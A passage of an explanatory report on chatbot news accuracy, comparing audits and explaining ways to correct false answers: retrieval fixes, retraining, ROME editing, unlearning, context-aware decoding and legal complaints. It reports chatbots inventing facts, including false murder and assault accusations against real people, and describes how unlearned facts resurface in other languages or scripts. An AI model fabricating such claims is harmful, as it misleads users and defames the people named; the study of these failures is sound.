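| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026: wrong multiple-choice answer | 15% | 10% | 4–6% |
| Forum AI, May 2026: at least one factual error | 9% | 41% | 25% |
| ISD, June 2026: incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, in English | 11% | 36% | 16% |

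Claude did best in NewsGuard's test and worst of the three in the last two. This is partly because all three companies released new model versions between the audits. The tests also measure different skills. NewsGuard tests whether a chatbot rejects a published falsehood, while Forum AI counts any wrong date, number or attribution. A chatbot could be good at recognizing propaganda and still get small details wrong. Anthropic asked to see the data behind Forum AI's results, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

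None of these figures is the chance that a reader's next answer will be wrong. To calculate that, researchers would need to know how often people ask each kind of question:

overall error rate = Σ (share of questions of each kind × error rate for that kind)

Suppose chatbots get 35% of questions about circulating false claims wrong, and 5% of all other news questions. If 2% of news questions are about such claims, the overall error rate is 5.6%. If 20% are, it is 11%. The 2% and 20% are hypothetical, because only the companies have the records needed to measure the real share. The overall rate depends on this share, so Google is right that an audit of rare questions doesn't describe normal use. But people are most likely to need a reliable answer when they have come across a false claim, so the error rate on such questions matters even if they are rare.

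### Whether chatbots are improving

The BBC's two rounds are the best evidence of improvement, because the same broadcaster graded the same four chatbots by similar standards. However, they cover only six months and end in June 2025. Later audits of newer models include some encouraging results, such as the high scores on same-day news and the low rate at which the models ISD tested affirmed election myths, but neither audit has an earlier edition for comparison.

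NPR's debunk rate was higher than the 65% NewsGuard reported for August 2025, but comparing the two doesn't show whether chatbots improved over the year, because NPR defined a debunk more strictly and tested only state propaganda. The chatbots in NewsGuard's July 2025 audit had also debunked 75% of the claims, and a third of the prompts in that audit were malign, while NPR used none.

The evidence that chatbots are getting worse is weak. It comes mainly from NewsGuard's tests, in which the rate of false answers rose from 18% to 35%. That rise depends on which months are compared, and part of it occurred because chatbots stopped refusing to answer. The later fall to 28% is equally weak evidence of improvement, because it is smaller than the change between July and August 2025.

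Each audit would need about 690 independent answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 35% to 28%. NewsGuard's audits have around 300 answers, covering ten claims. A monitor could come much closer to the required standard by testing hundreds of claims with one neutral question each, and by reporting results from leading and malign prompts separately. Full Fact is developing a benchmark because, it says, no independent public body regularly checks whether these products are accurate.

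## How to correct a false answer, and what each correction leaves behind

An editor can correct a false web page in minutes, but that won't fix a chatbot's answer if the model learned the claim in training. The correction has to suit the way the false claim got into the answer.

| Where the falsehood came from | Possible remedies | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A retrieved page | Correct the page, publish a correction elsewhere, or exclude the site | Copies on other sites |
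| Training | Train the model further, edit or unlearn the claim, or supply a reliable page | The claim in related questions or other languages |
| The user's question | Ask neutrally | The same error for other users who assume the claim |
| Invention | Supply a reliable page, or have the model decline | Other invented details |

Filtering the training corpus isn't in the table because it helps only models that a developer trains afterward.

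### Correcting what a search returns

The easiest remedy is to publish a clear correction. Search products often pass only an excerpt to the model, so the headline and first sentence should state the true version and include the words people are likely to search for. The headline "Anthropic restored access on July 1, not July 10" gives the model the right date even if it sees nothing else, whereas "Did Anthropic wait until July 10?" gives it only the wrong one.

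The evidence that corrections work is encouraging but limited. Full Fact found far fewer errors after publishing its fact checks than before, but it had no comparison group of uncorrected claims.

A company can also change which sources its product uses, or label each page's source so the model can take it into account. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) describes a test of such labels in Astute RAG, a system that groups retrieved passages that agree. The labels raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions, lowered it by 0.7 on another, and raised it by 0.6 overall. Excluding sites is a stronger measure, but it had no clear effect in GDI's small test with Claude.

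Licensing can give a chatbot reliable articles that publishers otherwise keep behind paywalls or crawler blocks, but access alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. Search Engine Journal reports that many broadcasters in the European Broadcasting Union's study lifted their blocks while collecting the chatbots' answers. Even so, 20% of the answers had significant accuracy problems. The study did not compare answers with and without access, so it can't show how much licensing would help.

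### Training the model on the truth

Tian and Rizoiu's repaired models usually named the right capital again, but some did badly in a game that depended on knowing it. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports a similar gap and investigates its cause.

Shi trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters on altered facts, for example that a person was now a citizen of Japan. When asked directly, the models gave the new fact 97% to 100% of the time. They then had to answer questions that built on it, such as who was head of state of that person's country, without writing out any steps. After ordinary further training, they got about 30% of these right, compared with 51% to 54% on the same kind of question about facts they already knew.

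A model processes text in a series of layers. To answer the question about the head of state, its middle layers have to represent "the country she is a citizen of" as Japan, so that later layers can find the right person. Ordinary training mostly changed the model's final output. In a late layer, Qwen2.5's internal numbers for the phrase were closer to the new answer than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before training. When Shi replaced those numbers with the ones the model produced when it read the new name, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version rose from 21–28% to 54–55%.

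Shi's own method adds a penalty during training:

penalty = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the list of internal numbers for the phrase, and e is the list the original model produces for the new name. A second penalty discourages changes to the same kind of fact about other people. With both penalties, the three models answered 62% to 71% of the follow-up questions correctly.

The correction still damaged related facts. Before it, the models had correctly answered questions about the same kind of fact for other subjects. They still got 46% to 66% of these right after Shi's method, but only 26% to 42% after ordinary training. Mixing a correction into a large and varied training set may do less damage than training on one fact at a time, as Shi did.

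### Editing one stored fact

Fact editing changes selected weights directly. ROME, a well-known method, treats part of a layer as a memory, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains. A "key" representing the subject retrieves a "value" representing the fact. If W is the table of weights, k the key and v the new value, the simplest edit of this kind is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

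Multiplying W′ by k gives v, so the subject now retrieves the new fact. A key unrelated to k, meaning at right angles to it, retrieves the same value as before. But similar subjects tend to have similar keys, so the edit can change facts about them too. A question that refers to the subject differently may produce a different key and fail to retrieve the new fact. ROME uses a more elaborate formula that reduces the effect on other facts.

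*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found that ROME works well on direct questions but poorly on two-step ones. Storing the new fact in several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, a 96% increase, which implies a rise from about 16% to about 32%. The extra copies also made the edits less specific and the model's language less natural.

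Researchers usually test an edit on the original prompt, on paraphrases and on unrelated prompts. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* cites evidence that edits can work less well on natural questions, in free-form answers and after a series of further edits. A company that used edits to keep a chatbot's news up to date would face all three conditions.

### Unlearning a claim

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on a particular text. In one common method, the developer trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the unwanted answer. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five languages, using facts about fictional authors.

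When Qwen2.5 had learned the facts in English, unlearning them in English cut its score on English questions from 93 to 3 out of 100. When it had learned them in German, its score on German questions fell from 90 to 49 after unlearning in English and to 87 after unlearning in Chinese.

Even where unlearning seemed to work, much of the knowledge was still in the model. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning mainly changed the later layers. They calculated the typical change and reversed it while the model was answering, without retraining. This recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The other half in Qwen may be gone, or recovering it may take another technique.

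Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested 174 combinations of language and script. They measured what was left as

R = (p after unlearning − p never trained) / (p before unlearning − p never trained)

where p is the probability of the answer and "never trained" refers to a comparison model that never saw the fact. R is 0 if unlearning worked completely and 1 if it changed nothing. In the language where each method did worst, R averaged 0.26, 0.49 and 0.75 for the three methods tested.

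A model that has unlearned a fact in one script may still give it in another. Skow and colleagues had a model unlearn a fact using Hindi questions written in Latin letters, which cut the probability of the answer to such a question from 54% to less than 0.1%. For the same question in Hindi's own script, the probability fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. Unlearning in every language would close more of these gaps, but in their experiments it also did more damage to other facts. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) mentions earlier work in which unlearning misinformation made models worse in unrelated languages.

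Unlearning also doesn't supply the truth. A chatbot that has unlearned a false date may decline to answer or invent another date.

### Overriding the model's memory with a page

A developer can correct a false answer without changing the model's weights by giving the model a reliable page to answer from. In one case, ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his children. According to Dawn, the privacy group noyb reported that ChatGPT stopped doing this once it began searching the web, but that the false information was still in the system. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that OpenAI replied that the complaint was about a version it had since improved with search.

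Both statements could be true, because search doesn't change the model's weights. But the model very probably invented the story, so there may be no stored copy to delete. It may still tend to produce such a story when it has no page to work from.

A correct page doesn't always prevail. When ChatGPT told Yle's Swedish-language service that Francis was still pope, the page it cited had the right information, according to the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). One way to give the page more influence is context-aware decoding, which Huang describes. The software calculates the probability of each possible next word with and without the page, and favors words that the page made more likely:

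score = a ln(p with page) − b ln(p without page)

Suppose a model has learned the wrong date, July 10, and is then given a page that says July 1. The weights a and b are both 1 in this example.

| Date | Probability without the page | Probability with the page | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 10 | 80% | 50% | −0.47 |
| July 1 | 5% | 45% | 2.20 |

This method makes July 1 far more likely than July 10, which would otherwise still be the more likely answer. But if the page had the wrong date and the model had learned the right one, the same calculation would favor the wrong date. Making a model rely more on pages therefore helps only if the pages are right.

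### What post-training does to misconceptions

Developers also correct common misconceptions during post-training, using example answers and pairs of better and worse answers. Direct preference optimization, the method Xiang and colleagues used for unlearning, trains on such pairs with the loss

loss = −ln σ(β[ln(p⁺/p₀⁺) − ln(p⁻/p₀⁻)])

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the better and worse answers, p₀ marks their values before this training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The formula doesn't require the model to lose what it learned about the worse answer.

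Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a base model gives a misconception 70% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time. If post-training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 50, the probability of the misconception falls to about 4%. Someone who asked the question in ten new chats would still have about a 37% chance of getting the misconception at least once. If casual wording then cut the odds of the correct answer by a factor of 20, the probability of the misconception would rise to about 48%. A model can therefore seem corrected when an editor asks one question and still fail on another.

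The experimental evidence mostly suggests that post-training makes learned falsehoods less likely to appear but doesn't remove them. Using probes, for example, Joshi and colleagues could usually find both the true and the false answer inside a small model. Xiang and colleagues also recovered unlearned facts, though those facts were about fictional authors and the model had learned to decline to answer, not to give a correction. Neither study measured how much of an old misconception remains in a commercial chatbot. Extensive post-training may teach the correct answer so well that users rarely see the old one.

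### Reporting the error

An outsider can't retrain or edit a commercial chatbot, but can report the error to the company. An ordinary user may not get the quick response that *The Washington Post* got over its voter guides. A report is more useful if it includes the full record and identifies the type of error.

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published with their study, lists 38 types of problem in seven groups. An answer can have several of them. These are some of the accuracy problems, with examples from the study.

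| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Fabricated facts | ChatGPT linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article about EU enlargement goals for 2040 |
| 1.2 Lack of fidelity to sources | Gemini listed "fentanyl-related items" among goods subject to tariffs, but its source described the tariffs as punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking |
| 1.3 Out-of-date information | Copilot used a 2023 article and gave NATO 30 members instead of 32 |
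| 1.6 Inaccurate scope | ChatGPT gave the number of British bird flu cases as the total for the UK and Europe |
| 1.8 Failure of reasoning | Perplexity treated a broadcaster's lack of coverage as a denial that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute |

These types describe what is wrong with an answer, but not always where the error came from. Type 1.1 covers false statements that appear fabricated and don't come from a cited source, so it would probably also include falsehoods the model learned in training. A false claim copied accurately from a propaganda site fits better under type 6.7, sources with inadequate editorial control. A report should therefore also give the error's likely origin and the evidence for it.

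The EBU and BBC also want AI companies to publish their own results regularly for each language and market. That could reveal errors that a company had fixed in English but not in other languages.

### Data protection complaints

In the European Union and Norway, people can complain under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate (Article 5(1)(d)). On March 20, 2025, noyb filed the Norwegian man's complaint against OpenAI under this article with Norway's data protection authority (noyb, 2025).

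Nearly 19 months later, Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling the complaint, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 14, 2026). It is unsettled whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data. The article suggests that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional.

The accuracy rule covers only information about people, so it won't help an editor who wants to correct a false claim about a battle or a vaccine. Even if a complaint succeeds, the correction may be hard to make, because in the unlearning experiments a fact could remain available in another language or script.

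### Defamation lawsuits

James Keene, an American author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over its AI Overviews. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the new complaint he filed on October 14. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence, citing a Wikipedia article that did not say so. According to the complaint, an overview in June 2026 repeated the life sentence and added a prison in North Carolina. He also alleges that false claims continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google. Keene hasn't proved these allegations. If they are accurate, the central claim persisted for over a year while its details changed, so a search for the original wording would have missed some of the later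 versions.

On July 24, 2026, Google also failed to get a Delaware case dismissed. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's older chatbot, Bard, made false sexual assault accusations. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck also accuses Google of deliberately building bias into the model, an allegation he got from the chatbot's output. The judge did not reject this theory at this early stage, but a chatbot's explanation of its own errors is weak evidence. Neither ruling decides whether Google is liable.

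A Munich court issued a temporary injunction barring Google from repeating false claims that linked two publishers to scams, according to Stanciuc's *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (2026). The court treated the AI Overviews as Google's own statements and found that none of the linked sources mentioned the alleged connections. Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal, as Tech Times reports in *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). An injunction like this can force a company to act, but it covers particular claims about particular people or businesses and doesn't tell the company how to stop its model from producing them.

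### Checking a fix

The first test is to repeat the recorded question in new chats with the same settings. How many chats this takes depends on p, the error rate before the correction. If the rate is still p, the chance that n new chats all avoid the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how many error-free chats bring that chance below 5%.

| Error rate before the fix | Chats needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
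| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |

For each question, the tester should record whether the chatbot answers correctly, repeats the old falsehood, gives a new one or declines to answer. A chatbot that replaces one wrong date, July 10, with another, July 8, no longer repeats the old falsehood but has given a new one.

The tester should then try reworded versions of the questions, including a casual one, a formal one and, if possible, one in another language or script. Of the rewordings Skow and colleagues tested, changing a modal verb, such as "can" or "might", left unlearned facts most accessible in all three model families. If the product allows it, the tester should also repeat the questions with search off. An error that returns only then is still in the model, and the search results had kept it out of the answers.

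The last test is a task that requires the corrected fact without asking for it directly. For the question about Anthropic, the tester could ask how many days its models were unavailable. Access stopped on June 12 and returned on July 1, so the answer should be 19. An answer of 28 would mean the chatbot was still using July 10, even if it gives the right date when asked directly. The tester should ask once for only the number and once for the steps as well, because a model may apply a corrected fact only when it writes out the steps. Requests for a timeline or a short briefing can also bring back the old claim, as they did with the Australian arson story.

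The tester can check whether the fix did any damage by asking a few questions about related facts, such as when the suspension began and why, and comparing the answers with those from before the fix. All of these tests are worth repeating when the company releases a new model, since an edit to the old model's weights may not carry over to the new one.
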